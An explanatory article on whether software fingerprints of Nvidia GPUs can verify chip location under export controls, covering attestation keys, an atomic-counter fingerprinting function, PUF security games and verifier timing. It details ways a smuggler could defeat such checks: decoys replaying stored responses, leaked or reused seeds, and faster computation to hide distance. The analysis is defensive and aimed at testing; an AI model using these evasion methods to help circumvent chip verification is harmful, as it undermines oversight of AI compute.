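# Can a GPU's hardware fingerprint be faked without the chip? Attacks on fingerprint-based verification and how they are tested

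## How a physical fingerprint would show which GPU is answering

Fingerprint-based verification is a proposed way to check remotely which individual graphics processing unit (GPU) is at a given place. GPUs are the chips companies use to train and run large AI models. No two GPUs leave the factory exactly alike, and a program running on a GPU can measure small differences in how its parts behave. The resulting numbers differ from chip to chip and serve as the chip's fingerprint. The program is called the fingerprinting function. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) proposed using such fingerprints to monitor where AI chips are after their sale, and built a first fingerprinting function. The proposal works only if nobody can produce the right numbers in time without the chip.

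### Delay checks and decoys

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers evade the restrictions. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, describes a reported case involving 2,400 chips. A front company that the smuggler had founded in Malaysia bought the chips and put them in a data centre there for inspectors to see, and the chips later went on to China. An inspector's visit shows where the chips are that day, while a check over the network could run every week.

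In delay-based location verification, the party checking the chip's location (the verifier) keeps a server at a known place. The server sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, that time sets a maximum distance between the server and the sender of the reply. Several servers in different places can narrow the position down further. The party that holds the chip (the prover) can always delay a reply to make the chip look more distant than it is, so the check can show that a chip is near a server, but not that it is far away. That is mostly enough for export controls, because a chip within a few hundred kilometres of a server in Kuala Lumpur is not in China.

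The clock only measures the distance to whatever device sent the reply. If the Malaysian data centre shipped its GPUs to China and left a cheap computer at the same network address, that computer could reply quickly enough to pass the timing check. To rule out this decoy, the reply must contain something that only the registered chip can produce. The prover might then have the decoy forward each message to the real chip in China and send back the chip's answer, but the detour would delay the reply enough for the verifier to detect it. The proof of identity therefore has to arrive in the same reply that the verifier is timing.

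### The key on the chip

At present, a chip proves its identity with a cryptographic key. It signs a message with its private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy says that during the delay check, a trusted "landmark server" sends a signal and the chip returns its authenticated identity. The article also mentions a successful demonstration with Nvidia's H100 chips.

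Nvidia's keys are part of a feature set it calls Confidential Computing. The company's white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), describes a key fused onto the GPU but gives few details of how it works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues, in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together much of the rest by watching the traffic between Nvidia's software and an H100 and by reading Nvidia's patents. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a different permanent secret, the Device Identity Key, into fuses on each chip. Only one security processor inside the GPU can read it. When the GPU starts up, it combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, the Attestation Key, which it uses to sign a report on its state. The verifier checks a chain of five certificates leading up to Nvidia's root certificate, asks an Nvidia service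 whether the company has revoked any of them, and compares the measurements in the report with Nvidia's reference values. This procedure is called attestation.

A prover who extracts the secret from the chip can put it into the decoy, which can then produce signatures as valid as the GPU's. Nvidia does not claim to prevent this. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that Confidential Computing should withstand software attacks, replayed messages and "basic physical attacks", meaning devices inserted on the wiring between the GPU and the rest of the machine. They list "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope. Gu and colleagues give an example of the excluded kind, which is opening the chip's package to probe the connections inside. They consider this difficult and very likely to destroy the silicon.

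Leaving such attacks out makes sense for a product that protects a customer's data on a machine in someone else's data centre, but in location verification the suspect owns the machine and can work on it in private for as long as necessary. A suspect with thousands of chips can ruin some while learning how to extract a key, though not all of them, because a smuggler wants to keep using the chip whose key the decoy holds. CNAS says that commercial mechanisms of this sort are not typically built to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access. Tee and Happel name two laboratory tools that might extract a key: the focused ion beam, which can cut into a circuit at microscopic scale, and the laser scanning microscope. They call extraction possible but report no case of it on an Nvidia GPU, so they base their argument against keys on what such tools have done elsewhere and on what Nvidia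 declines to promise.

An attacker can also get in through the server's main processor. Nvidia's protection works only together with a protected virtual machine on that processor, and Gu and colleagues point out that breaking into the virtual machine undermines the GPU's protection too. They list several published flaws in both AMD's and Intel's versions of this virtual machine protection. Such a break exposes data and lets the attacker control what the GPU runs. It does not by itself reveal the fused key, which stays inside the GPU, so it matters less for the decoy problem than for Confidential Computing customers.

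Nvidia's own location software also seems to rely on attestation. Nvidia first offered the service, now called Fleet Intelligence, as an option for data-centre operators, and said at the time that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology. The operator installs a small program that sends data about each GPU to Nvidia. According to TechInformed, citing Reuters, the tool estimates location partly from the time it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers, and Nvidia planned to enable this first on its Blackwell chips because their attestation is stronger. Nvidia lists attestation as one of the three main parts of the general release. On 30 November 2026 the service became mandatory for some customers. Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Nvidia will require it of "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside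 the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the service now covers more than 100,000 GPUs, by Nvidia's count, and that Nvidia also plans physical inspections but has not disclosed any penalties.

Congress is close to making some such mechanism compulsory. The Chip Security Act, which dates from May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require one on exported advanced AI chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which gives the department up to a year after enactment and lets it choose among several mechanisms, including periodic on-site audits and timed pings. By 11 November, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the act, according to *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*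 (The Korea Times, 2026). In early December, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland) reported from unnamed sources that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to keep it in the final bill. Congress had not yet released the final text or voted on it. The committee's version calls for "reliable verification" using techniques that are feasible at the time, but does not specify how a chip should prove its identity.

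### Reading the silicon instead

A fingerprint would replace the stored secret with a property of the chip itself. The idea comes from the physically unclonable function (PUF), a physical object whose responses to challenges depend on random variations in its manufacturing, so even its maker cannot produce a second one that responds the same way. An attacker can't use an ion beam to extract a key from a memory cell or fuse, because no key is stored there, but may still find another way to forge the responses.

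GPUs are a natural place to look for such accidents because they contain so many copies of the same circuit. *A Hardware Fingerprint Using GPU Core Frequency Variations* (Li, Fu and Luo, 2015) attributes the differences between copies to doping atoms, which land at random in each transistor, and to flaws in the lenses that project the circuit pattern, which affect whole neighbourhoods of the chip. Both change how quickly transistors switch. In the paper's preliminary experiments, the fastest core on a GPU could run at up to 2.2 times the frequency of the slowest. The proposed design picks 128 of the 2,880 cores on an Nvidia GPU of that period and sorts each by speed into one of four bands. The boundaries lie at the average and at 0.674 standard deviations on either side, so a core is equally likely to fall into any band. Each core contributes two bits, giving the chip a 256-bit fingerprint.

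The design had two drawbacks for location checks. It needed extra timing circuits, which a manufacturer would have to build into every chip, and it produced only one fingerprint. Li and colleagues conceded that anyone who saw the fingerprint once could store it in another device and impersonate the GPU. They planned to extend the scheme to many challenges, each with its own answer.

Later researchers dropped the extra circuits and measured the GPU in software. Most came from web privacy research, where the concern is that a website could recognise a visitor's computer by its graphics chip. In *DRAWNAPART* (2022), Laor, Mehanna, Durey and colleagues used a web page to make the GPU draw a set of points, many at a time. The program returned a fixed value immediately for most points and ran a slow calculation for a chosen few. The drawing could not finish until the slowest unit running that calculation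 had finished, so the total time gave some information about the units' speed. Repeating this with different choices of points produced a list of timings that served as the fingerprint.

*Fingerprinting With Atomic Counters*, a 2020 undergraduate thesis at the University of Texas at Austin, focused on another feature that browsers were about to expose, the atomic operation. Hohentanner, Kemmerzell and Florschütz used atomic operations to build a fingerprint in *Unveiling privacy risks in WebGPU through hardware-based device fingerprinting* (2025). Tee and Happel then adapted their method.

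The privacy studies give good reason to believe that software can tell GPUs apart. They provide much less evidence about forgery, because nobody in their setting has a motive to forge a fingerprint. A web user who resents being recognised only wants to avoid being identified, while a smuggler needs a decoy whose fingerprint exactly matches that of a specific enrolled chip.

### A race for one counter

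An Nvidia GPU consists largely of repeated processing blocks called streaming multiprocessors (SMs); an H200 has 132. Each SM runs many threads, which are single sequences of instructions. The SMs share data through the L2 cache, which sits between them and the GPU's main memory. If two threads try to add 1 to the same number at the same moment, one addition can be lost, because both may read 5 and then write 6. An atomic operation prevents this by reading, adding and writing in one step that no other thread can interrupt. When many SMs atomically increment one counter, their requests go through one at a time, and each SM gets back the value the counter had just before its own increment, which shows its place in the queue.

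Tee and Happel's scheme begins with enrolment, which they call "registration", before the chips are sold. The verifier generates random numbers, called seeds, then runs the fingerprinting function on each chip with each seed and records the results. After the sale, the verifier from time to time sends the chip a seed that it has not sent before, and the chip runs the function and returns the fingerprint. The verifier checks that the fingerprint matches the record for that chip and seed, and that it arrived within the expected time. Without seeds, each chip would have only one fingerprint, a weakness that Li and colleagues had already seen in their own design.

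The function itself runs on all the SMs in parallel. In the simplified form that Tee and Happel print, it goes like this:

1. The GPU does some warm-up work, presumably so that it reaches a steady state before the measurement.
2. Each SM feeds the seed into a pseudorandom number generator, which picks one of the SM's threads to take part in the current round. All the others sit it out.
3. The chosen thread waits for a delay that also depends on the seed. Threads and delays vary from round to round and from SM to SM.
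4. The thread adds 1 to the global counter with an atomic operation and stores the value that it found there.
5. The SMs go on to the next round. At fixed intervals the program makes them all wait for each other, which Tee and Happel say perturbs the results further.

The fingerprint is the list of all the stored values from all the SMs, joined end to end. To compare two fingerprints, the verifier takes the difference at each position, ignores its sign, and adds everything up:

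d(f, g) = |f₁ − g₁| + |f₂ − g₂| + … + |fₙ − gₙ|

Suppose an imaginary GPU has three SMs and runs a single round. If the first SM reaches the counter first, the third comes next and the second comes last, the fingerprint is (0, 2, 1). On another GPU with the same seed, and so the same delays, the second SM might just beat the third, giving (0, 1, 2). The distance between the two fingerprints is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. Real fingerprints contain many rounds. In the printed code, the counter never resets to zero and nothing synchronizes the SMs between the waiting points, so a small lead in one round can carry over into later rounds and add up.

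Part of every response therefore does not depend on the individual chip. An SM that has to wait a long time will come late on any H200. Differences between chips show mainly where the delays alone do not clearly determine the order. When Tee and Happel plot their data, they subtract the average at each position to remove the common part, which makes the differences between GPUs stand out.

Nobody has established exactly which physical differences decide the close calls. Tee and Happel say they found the function by trial and error, since Nvidia does not publish the inner workings of its chips. They also say that the printed version leaves out details that the accuracy depends on, and they refer readers to a public repository with the full code and data. A prover can read that code too, so the scheme's security does not depend on keeping the function secret.

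### What the test measured

Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s from the cloud provider vast.ai and ran the function on each GPU ten times with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. Each run took about 2.9 seconds. Fingerprints from the same GPU were generally much closer together than fingerprints from different GPUs, though a GPU occasionally produced a fingerprint far from its others.

To imitate enrolment and later checking, they treated eight of the ten runs for each GPU and seed as the enrolled record and the other two as fresh responses, and averaged the results over the possible ways of dividing the runs. A fresh response counted as correct if its closest match in the record, among all 24 GPUs, came from the same GPU. This was true of 98.8% of responses, with a 95% confidence interval from 97.3% to 99.5%. Letting the verifier run the function twice and keep the better match compensated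 for the occasional bad run and raised accuracy to 100%, with an interval from 98.5% to 100%. In a separate test on eight GPUs with 16 seeds, the fingerprints for different seeds were also clearly distinct, which is necessary to prevent a response to one seed from passing for a response to another.

These are strong results for a first attempt on unmodified hardware, and the method is simple, since the comparison involves no machine learning. The intervals come from the usual binomial formula, which treats the 480 single trials and 240 pairs as independent, but all the trials come from the same 24 chips. The intervals therefore describe how well the method would do on further runs with those chips. A sample of 24 chips can hardly show how often two GPUs among hundreds of thousands would happen to look alike. Tee and Happel expect that larger numbers of GPUs would require more fingerprints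 per chip, both at enrolment and at each check.

The test was also easier than a location check. Picking the nearest of 24 candidates always yields an answer, but a real verifier already knows which chip should reply and has to accept or reject the response. That requires a limit on how far the response can differ from the expected fingerprint, and the paper gives no error rates for any such limit. It also doesn't report a trial of the location check itself, or how much the 2.9 seconds varied between runs. That variation matters because the verifier has to subtract the computing time before converting the remaining time into physical distance, and light could circle the Earth about twenty times in 2.9 seconds.

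It is also unknown whether a GPU keeps its fingerprint over the years. Tee and Happel list transport, power cycling, and temperature changes among the effects still to be tested, and Li and colleagues warned in 2015 that wear slows the cores down. An encouraging related result comes from *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (June 2026), which describes a map of timings across the SMs of two newer Nvidia GPUs, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000. Under heavy load the map hardly changed within a run, and every later snapshot correlated with the first at 0.9998 or more. But the two GPUs were different products with different numbers of SMs (170 and 188), so they were easy to tell apart, and the paper relies on earlier work by others for the harder case of two GPUs of the same model. The correlations were also measured within single runs, so they do not show whether the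 map would stay the same over years.

### The condition that nobody has shown to hold

All these measurements come from GPUs that run the function honestly. They show that genuine chips differ, which the scheme needs, but a high re-identification rate is no evidence that a fake response would fail. Tee and Happel say the scheme also requires that a prover without live access to the chip be unable to produce the fingerprint within the expected time. They call this condition difficult, and it has two parts.

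The first concerns speed. A prover who finds a shortcut in the code, or overclocks the GPU (runs it at a higher clock rate than Nvidia intends), finishes early and can use the time saved to send the signal over a longer distance. The fingerprint then comes from the genuine chip, but the chip is in the wrong place.

The second is that the prover must not be able to simulate the chip, or predict its responses with some other model, accurately and quickly enough to satisfy the verifier. This must hold even if the prover has the function's code and other GPUs' responses to the same seed, and so may already know the part of the answer that all H200s share. An imitation only has to fall within the distance the verifier accepts. Since a genuine GPU sometimes strays far from its own record, the verifier has to accept a larger distance to avoid false alarms, which can also let less accurate imitations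 pass.

Tee and Happel report no attempt at either kind of attack. They think showing that the condition holds would probably take several rounds of red-teaming, with help from people who know the chips' internals. They found their function by trial and error, so they also have no theory of the hardware that implies the function is hard to fake.

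## Stating the attack to be ruled out, and excluding stored answers

A test of whether someone can fake a fingerprint must specify what the attacker may have and what counts as success. Cryptographers do this by describing a game between an attacker and a verifier. A scheme counts as secure if no attacker with realistic resources can win with more than a small, stated probability.

### The smuggler's game

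*On the Foundations of Physical Unclonable Functions* (Rührmair, Sölter and Sehnke, 2009) defines a "strong" PUF with a game of this kind. An adversary, Eve, gets the object and its measuring apparatus for a fixed period, by default at least a day, and may do anything to the object that current technology allows. After she loses access, the verifier picks a challenge at random. If she can give the right response more than 90% of the time, the object is not a strong PUF. The threshold is high because many PUFs answer with a single bit, which anyone can guess half the time, though the paper describes the figure as somewhat arbitrary. The definition also requires that even the manufacturer be unable to build a second object with the same responses.

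Eve has no deadline in that game. In *SIMPL Systems*, Rührmair (2009) added a deadline for a related kind of device, which anyone can simulate from a public description, but only more slowly than the device runs. Eve must answer within twice the longest time the genuine device needs. This limit is strict enough to establish identity but far too loose to establish location. With Tee and Happel's function, it would leave 2.9 seconds to spare, enough time for a signal to arrive from anywhere on Earth.

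Neither game fits a smuggled GPU exactly, which is a common problem. Armknecht, Moriyama and colleagues (2016), in *Towards a Unified Security Model for Physically Unclonable Functions*, criticized earlier models for being tailored to particular applications or PUF designs. The main difference here is that Eve has only temporary access to the device. In the first game she must hand back an object that still responds as before, and in the second her total time with the device is limited. A smuggler owns the chip and can keep using it, even while the verifier's clock is running, provided the chip is somewhere it should not be.

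With that change, and with the conditions that Tee and Happel set, the game for a GPU looks like this:

1. Before the sale, the verifier enrols the chip on a list of random seeds and keeps the list secret.
2. The prover then has the chip for years. It also has the full code of the fingerprinting function, a laboratory, and as many other GPUs of the same model as it can buy. It can run any seed on any of them.
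3. The prover moves the chip out of the permitted area and leaves whatever equipment it likes in its place, with a fast network link between the two.
4. The verifier picks an unused seed at random from the list, sends it and starts the clock.
5. The prover wins if its response f′ is close enough to the enrolled fingerprint f and arrives in time, that is, if d(f′, f) ≤ θ and t ≤ t_max.

Here d is the distance between two fingerprints, θ is the largest distance the verifier accepts, and t_max is the deadline. The prover starts without the seed list or Nvidia's internal design documents. Either could leak, which would make the game easier for the prover to win.

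A tester can show that a scheme loses this game but not that it wins, because a later attacker may find a better attack. Rührmair and colleagues therefore call an unbroken design only a "candidate" in their survey. Of the nine PUF designs they examined, only two, both optical, were still candidates for a strong PUF. All seven electronic designs had failed.

### Two ways to win

The prover can cheat by having the genuine chip answer from the wrong place or by having something else answer from the right place. Only response timing can expose the first attack, and only the fingerprint can expose the second. A scheme therefore needs a separate test for each, and a good result on one is no evidence about the other.

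These attacks have established names in research on distance bounding, a class of protocols that make a device prove it is nearby by answering quickly. *Security Analysis of two Distance-Bounding Protocols* (2011) lists four. In distance fraud, a dishonest device pretends to be closer than it is, as a smuggled GPU would if it ran the function faster than the verifier expected. In impersonation fraud, one device poses as another, as a decoy does when it works alone. In mafia fraud, an attacker relays messages to an honest device whose owner isn't colluding, so this attack matters less when the owner is the suspect.

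In the fourth, terrorist fraud, a distant dishonest device actively helps an accomplice near the verifier. This is the closest match to a smuggler with a decoy in Malaysia and a live link to the chip in China. The usual definition adds that the help must not give the accomplice any advantage in later attacks, since the device's owner may not want to be impersonated later. A smuggler owns both machines and doesn't need this restriction, so he may copy everything the chip can reveal into the decoy in advance. During the check, the decoy may also predict the easy parts of the answer while the chip supplies whatever can still arrive in time. The strong-PUF game leaves out this combination because Eve no longer has the object during the check.

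Putting a PUF into a distance-bounding protocol does not automatically stop such collusion. *Distance Bounding based on PUF* (Igier and Vaudenay, 2016) contradicts the designers' claim that an earlier protocol resisted terrorist fraud, then proves that a slightly modified version does. A proof like this is about the exchange of messages, so it cannot establish that a particular program on an H200 behaves as a PUF should.

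The timing half of the scheme has a precedent in software-based attestation, which checks a device by whether it computes the right result fast enough. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) does this on Nvidia's A100. The verifier sends random values, and a program on the GPU uses them to compute a checksum over its own code. If an attacker has altered the program, the checksum should be wrong or late. The correct checksum is the same on every A100, so receiving it on time shows that the right code ran on fast enough hardware but does not identify the chip.

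SAGE also has an easier task than a location check, because its verifier runs on the same machine as the GPU, over a connection with a delay of roughly 500 nanoseconds, and its threat model excludes physical attacks on the chip. Sadeghi, Schulz and Wachsmann (2011) had earlier combined software attestation with a PUF so that a verifier could authenticate a remote device even if provers helped each other. Fingerprint-based location verification combines them similarly, but its PUF is an ordinary GPU not designed for the purpose.

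### Honest chips and forgers

Tee and Happel's accuracy test could only detect confusion between honest chips. The same is true of *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026), which reports telling two L40s apart with 100% accuracy. Neither result shows whether the method would catch an attacker who had practised imitating a particular chip.

*A Formal Foundation for the Security Features of Physical Functions* separates three properties that a PUF needs: robustness (stable answers), unclonability and unpredictability. Re-identification accuracy depends on robustness and on differences between chips, but it does not measure how hard a response is to predict.

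A real check has to accept or reject, so it can go wrong in two ways. A false rejection happens when the genuine chip answers at the right place and the verifier turns it down. A false acceptance happens when the verifier accepts a response that the enrolled chip did not produce for that challenge. For a given limit θ, the two rates are:

false rejection rate = share of genuine responses with d > θ

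false acceptance rate = share of other responses with d ≤ θ

The second rate depends on what "other responses" means. It measures how often two chips happen to look alike if the responses come from other honest H200s, and how well the scheme resists forgery if they are the best available forgeries. The rate can be close to zero in the first case and close to one in the second.

Suppose that a GPU's responses usually lie at a distance of 100 from its record, but one in 50 lies at 400, and no other GPU's responses come closer than 500. A limit of 400 accepts every genuine response and rejects every other GPU, but it also lets a forger pass every time with a rough imitation at a distance of 350, three and a half times as far off as a typical genuine response. Lowering the limit to 150 would stop this forger but reject one genuine response in 50. With 100,000 GPUs checked daily, that is 2,000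 false alarms a day, and a regulator would soon want the limit raised again.

These numbers are invented, but Tee and Happel's data do contain occasional outliers like this. Their method of handling noise also helps a forger. Only the closest of the eight enrolled runs counts, so an imitation has to resemble just one of them. A rule that keeps the better of two attempts also gives the forger a second attempt. If each attempt independently succeeds 30% of the time, at least one of the two will succeed 51% of the time.

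It is safer to send many different seeds and require most of the answers to match. In Rührmair's identification protocol the verifier sends k challenges, and a forger who succeeds with probability ε on each passes all of them with probability ε^k. Suppose that the genuine chip passes on 98.8% of seeds, borrowing the re-identification figure as a stand-in, and that a very good forger passes on 90%. With 50 seeds and independent errors, the results would be:

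| Rule | Genuine chip passes | Forger passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 50 must match | 55% | 0.5% |
| Up to 3 may fail | 99.7% | 25% |

Allowing three failures makes the check usable for honest owners, but it also makes this forger about fifty times more likely to pass. A forger who matched only half the seeds would have practically no chance under either rule, so using many seeds protects well against mediocre forgeries. An attacker's model doesn't have to be perfect, however. van Dijk and Jin (2023) say that an attacker can break a PUF design once a trained prediction model reaches "significant accuracy". A red team should therefore report how often its forgeries pass on a single seed at a stated limit, and the false rejection rate at the same limit. Nobody has published either figure for a GPU fingerprint.

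### Recording the answers in advance

The easiest forgery needs no model of the chip. The prover runs the function on the genuine chip before moving it, saves the responses, and stores them on the decoy. Every saved response is authentic, so no limit on distance can detect the forgery. The verifier's only defence is to ask for a response that the prover has not saved.

Rührmair calls this requirement immunity against full read-out. There must be very many possible challenges, or reading out the responses must be slow, or both. The ring-oscillator PUF, one of the electronic designs that failed in the survey by Rührmair and colleagues, does not meet this requirement. It contains small circuits that oscillate at slightly different speeds. A challenge specifies two of them, and the response indicates which is faster. With 1,000 circuits, there are fewer than 500,000 pairs to record. The attacker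 does not need to record them all, because a list of the circuits in order of speed is enough to answer every challenge.

Tee and Happel's function does much better against plain recording. In their printed code, the seed is an integer, which has 32 bits on Nvidia GPUs and so about 4.3 billion possible values. At 2.9 seconds each, one chip would need about 395 years to answer them all. Buying more GPUs does not help, since each has its own fingerprint. A prover who ran the chip on nothing else for five years would record answers for about 1.3% of the seeds, enough for the decoy to answer one challenge in 79.

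Seed length matters a great deal here, because with 16 bits a single chip could answer every seed in 2.2 days. Going from 32 bits to 64 would add almost no work for the verifier, which enrols only the seeds it plans to use. However, the function's random number generator would have to actually use the extra bits.

Enrolment is where the verifier pays. One seed a day for five years is 1,825 seeds, and with eight runs for each the time per GPU is:

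1,825 × 8 × 2.9 s ≈ 42,300 s ≈ 11.8 hours

For 100,000 GPUs this comes to about 1.2 million GPU-hours before the sale. Enrolment for the 50-seed check would take longer. Even if run only once a week, the check would use 13,000 seeds in five years and need about three and a half days of enrolment per GPU. Fewer runs per seed would shorten this, but Tee and Happel do not report how accurate the method is with fewer than eight. They also propose developing many different fingerprinting functions, so that a prover who has broken the known ones would still risk being tested with a new one. The verifier has to enrol each chip separately for every function before the chip leaves its control.

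Rührmair and colleagues mention a protocol for refreshing a server's list of challenges and responses, but say it is insecure against someone who listens to the communication and has physical access to the PUF more than once. A smuggler who owns the chip can do both, so the list can't be safely topped up over the network and has to last until an inspector visits the chip and enrols it again.

### Seeds that the prover sees too early

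All these calculations assume that the prover learns each seed only when the clock starts. If someone leaks the list of 1,825 seeds, the genuine chip can answer them all in about an hour and a half, or in 11.8 hours if the prover runs each seed eight times to have a choice of answers. The decoy can then use those stored answers to pass every check for five years.

The seeds could leak during enrolment, because they have to reach the GPU and whoever controls its host machine can copy them. They could also leak from the verifier's database, which is worse because the database holds the responses too. A thief who gets both can load them onto a decoy without access to the chip. Fingerprinting therefore avoids keeping a secret on the chip but requires the verifier to keep its database secret. With Nvidia's keys, the verifier stores only public keys and certificates, which a thief can't use to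 sign.

A website protects stored passwords by keeping only a scrambled version of each, called a hash. Hashing does not work directly for GPU fingerprints, because two runs on the same chip give slightly different data, and even a slight difference produces a completely different hash. SAGE avoids the problem because its verifier can compute the correct checksum itself, so it can create a new challenge whenever it needs one. A GPU fingerprint comes from physical differences that the verifier cannot calculate, so the verifier needs a stored record of the fingerprint.

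A prover can also learn seeds early without a leak if the verifier uses one list for all chips. Suppose a company has 1,000 enrolled GPUs and the verifier sends a seed to the first on Monday. The company can run that seed on the other 999 the same day and store the answers. If the verifier sends the seed to the second GPU on Tuesday, a decoy can return the stored answer. Tee and Happel require a unique seed for each check but do not specify whether it must be new to the chip or new to everyone. It should be new to everyone, because two owners could otherwise help each other in the same way. The easiest way to ensure this is to use a separate random list for each chip.

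Retries cause a similar problem. If a decoy fails to answer and the owner blames the network, the verifier must not send the same seed again, because by then the chip in China has had time to compute the answer.

This also affects the paired runs that raised Tee and Happel's accuracy to 100%, because both runs in a pair used the same seed. Suppose a verifier did this in a real check, timed each run separately and kept the better match. The decoy could forward the seed to China at once, return a wrong answer on time for the first run, and receive the genuine fingerprint a fraction of a second later. It could then wait nearly three seconds before submitting that fingerprint as the second run. Timing the two runs together would not help, since the distant chip needs to complete only one good run in the time allowed for two. The verifier would have to use a new seed for the second run, send it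 only after the first reply, and enforce a separate deadline for each reply. That would double the number of seeds to enrol, and enrolment for daily checks would take about 23.5 hours per GPU. Nobody has tried this attack, and Tee and Happel do not describe how a verifier would time the pair, but the attack follows directly from using a seed twice.

### A certificate without a challenge

A second proposal for identifying GPUs by software, *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* by Faruk Alpay and Taylan Alpay, shows what happens when there is no seed. It is meant for customers who rent a GPU and want to check that the provider has not swapped or moved it. The program measures how long each SM takes to read from various places in memory, summarizes the measurements, and computes a certificate that anyone can check without a GPU.

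To test how steady the measurements are, Alpay and Alpay kept an RTX 5090 under full load for six hours and took 358 snapshots, about one a minute. The median jitter per SM was 0.09 clock cycles, or 0.025% of the average reading time. They used five rented GPUs, each a different product. When they compared the RTX 5090 with an RTX PRO 6000, a classifier assigned every SM to the correct GPU from the pattern of its timings, even after they removed differences in average speed.

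Their threat model includes a provider who replays evidence from another machine, so the certificate ought to prevent this. It has the form:

C = H(source) ‖ H(config) ‖ H(S) ‖ H(R) ‖ M

H hashes a file, and ‖ denotes concatenation. The first two digests cover the program's source code and settings, S is the summary of the measurements, R is the archive of raw data, and M holds the decision rule and details about the device. The verifier recomputes the hashes of the summary, code and settings, compares them with the certificate, and applies the decision rule to the summary.

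The verifier contributes nothing to this formula at the time of the check. A provider can measure the genuine GPU once, store the summary, and present it a year later with hashes that still match. It can also make up a summary by adding a little random noise to the old one, since anyone can compute the hashes without a secret key. The hashes prove that nobody has changed the data since the certificate was made, but not that a GPU has just produced the data, or that any GPU ever did. The paper's B200 tests use several random seeds for a statistical estimate, but the verifier does not supply them. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge in their limitations that the certificate "proves consistency of the measured evidence".

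Alpay and Alpay nonetheless argue that the fingerprint closes the relay gap, because a proxy at the claimed site would not reproduce the enrolled GPU's timing map. But a proxy with a copy of the map would not need to measure it. The location test does not close the gap either. To locate the B200, Alpay and Alpay had probes around the world measure the round-trip time to an open network port on the host, and 168 of them placed it within 44 km of the claimed data centre. Any computer at that address could have answered those probes. The certificate contains both the network timings and the GPU's map, but the replies that the probes timed did not include the GPU's answer.

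To rule out stored answers, the verifier has to send a random number that changes the measurement itself. If the number were only included in the hash, the provider could not resend an old certificate unchanged, but it could still hash the old measurements with the new number. Asking for the timings of a random selection of SMs and memory locations would not be enough either, because the map for the RTX 5090, with 170 SMs and 32 probe positions, has only 5,440 entries. A decoy could store them all and look up the ones requested, in much the same way as a sorted list defeats the ring-oscillator PUF. In Tee and Happel's function, the seed changes which threads race and how long each one waits, so the decoy would have to work out how a new race would end.

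## Testing whether the fingerprint can be computed faster than expected

A prover who cannot store the answers in advance can still have the decoy forward each seed to the genuine chip. The fingerprint will then match but arrive late, unless the chip computes it fast enough to make up for the forwarding delay.

### What a millisecond is worth

Let T be the total time between the verifier's message and the reply, and C the time that the verifier expects the function to take. The verifier treats the rest as travel time. If signals move at speed v, the chip can be no farther away than

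D = (T − C) × v / 2

The formula divides by two because the signal has to go there and back. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay use the same formula but leave out the computing time. They set v at 200 km per millisecond, two thirds of the speed of light, which is roughly how fast a signal travels in optical fibre.

Now suppose that the chip really needs only C − s. The verifier still subtracts C, so it places the chip too close by

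h = s × v / 2 = 100 km for each millisecond saved

The saved time s is the prover's timing slack. Tee and Happel's function runs for about 2.9 seconds, so saving 0.1% of that (2.9 milliseconds) lets the prover hide 290 km of distance, and saving 1% hides 2,900 km. Saving 0.9% would be enough to hide the distance between Guangzhou and Kuala Lumpur, which is about 2,550 km. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so a prover who can save 200 milliseconds, or 7% of the run time, can put the chip anywhere.

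In practice the prover has to save somewhat more time, because cables do not run straight and network equipment adds delays. But the figure of 200 km per millisecond is safe only if the prover uses fibre. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, and a verifier who wants a guarantee has to assume that speed. The prover can then hide 150 km of distance for each millisecond saved.

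The deadline also has to include a margin, because an honest chip's computing time varies from run to run. A prover can use that margin to operate from farther away without speeding up the computation. Imprecision in the network measurement allows even more distance. For a machine in Sofia, Alpay and Alpay measured the round trip to 30 reference points, and the tightest limit was a radius of 3,168 km, which did not rule out Reykjavik. Denser probes around their B200 reduced the radius to 79 km. At that precision, the computing time becomes by far the largest source of error.

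### How steady a GPU's run times are

Tee and Happel give no spread for their 2.9 seconds, so the closest published measurements come from work on a different problem. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) sent puzzles to a GPU and timed the answers to find out remotely how heavily it was being used, without trusting the GPU or its host machine.

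One of their puzzles is a verifiable delay function, a long chain of calculations in which each step needs the result of the step before, so extra cores cannot speed up a single chain. They ran 256 such chains side by side on a T4, an older Nvidia data-centre GPU, each about a million squarings long. Over 100 runs, the time averaged 5.216 seconds, with a standard deviation of 18 milliseconds. That is very steady for their purpose, but in a location check 18 milliseconds correspond to 1,800 km.

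If the running time of Tee and Happel's function varied by the same proportion (0.35%), its standard deviation would be 10 milliseconds, equivalent to 1,000 km of distance. A verifier who set the deadline 2.5 standard deviations above the average, to avoid rejecting honest chips, would allow an extra 25 milliseconds. A chip 2,500 km too far away could then pass about half the time while running the official code at its normal speed. The timing of the race for a counter on an H200 may vary more or less than that of big-number arithmetic on a T4. Anyone who rents an H200 can measure this variation with the published code.

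Averaging reduces this kind of noise. The mean of 100 runs on the T4 would have a standard error of 1.8 milliseconds, equivalent to 180 km, but the runs would take nearly nine minutes of GPU time. Averaging would not help against a prover whose chip is 1% faster on every run.

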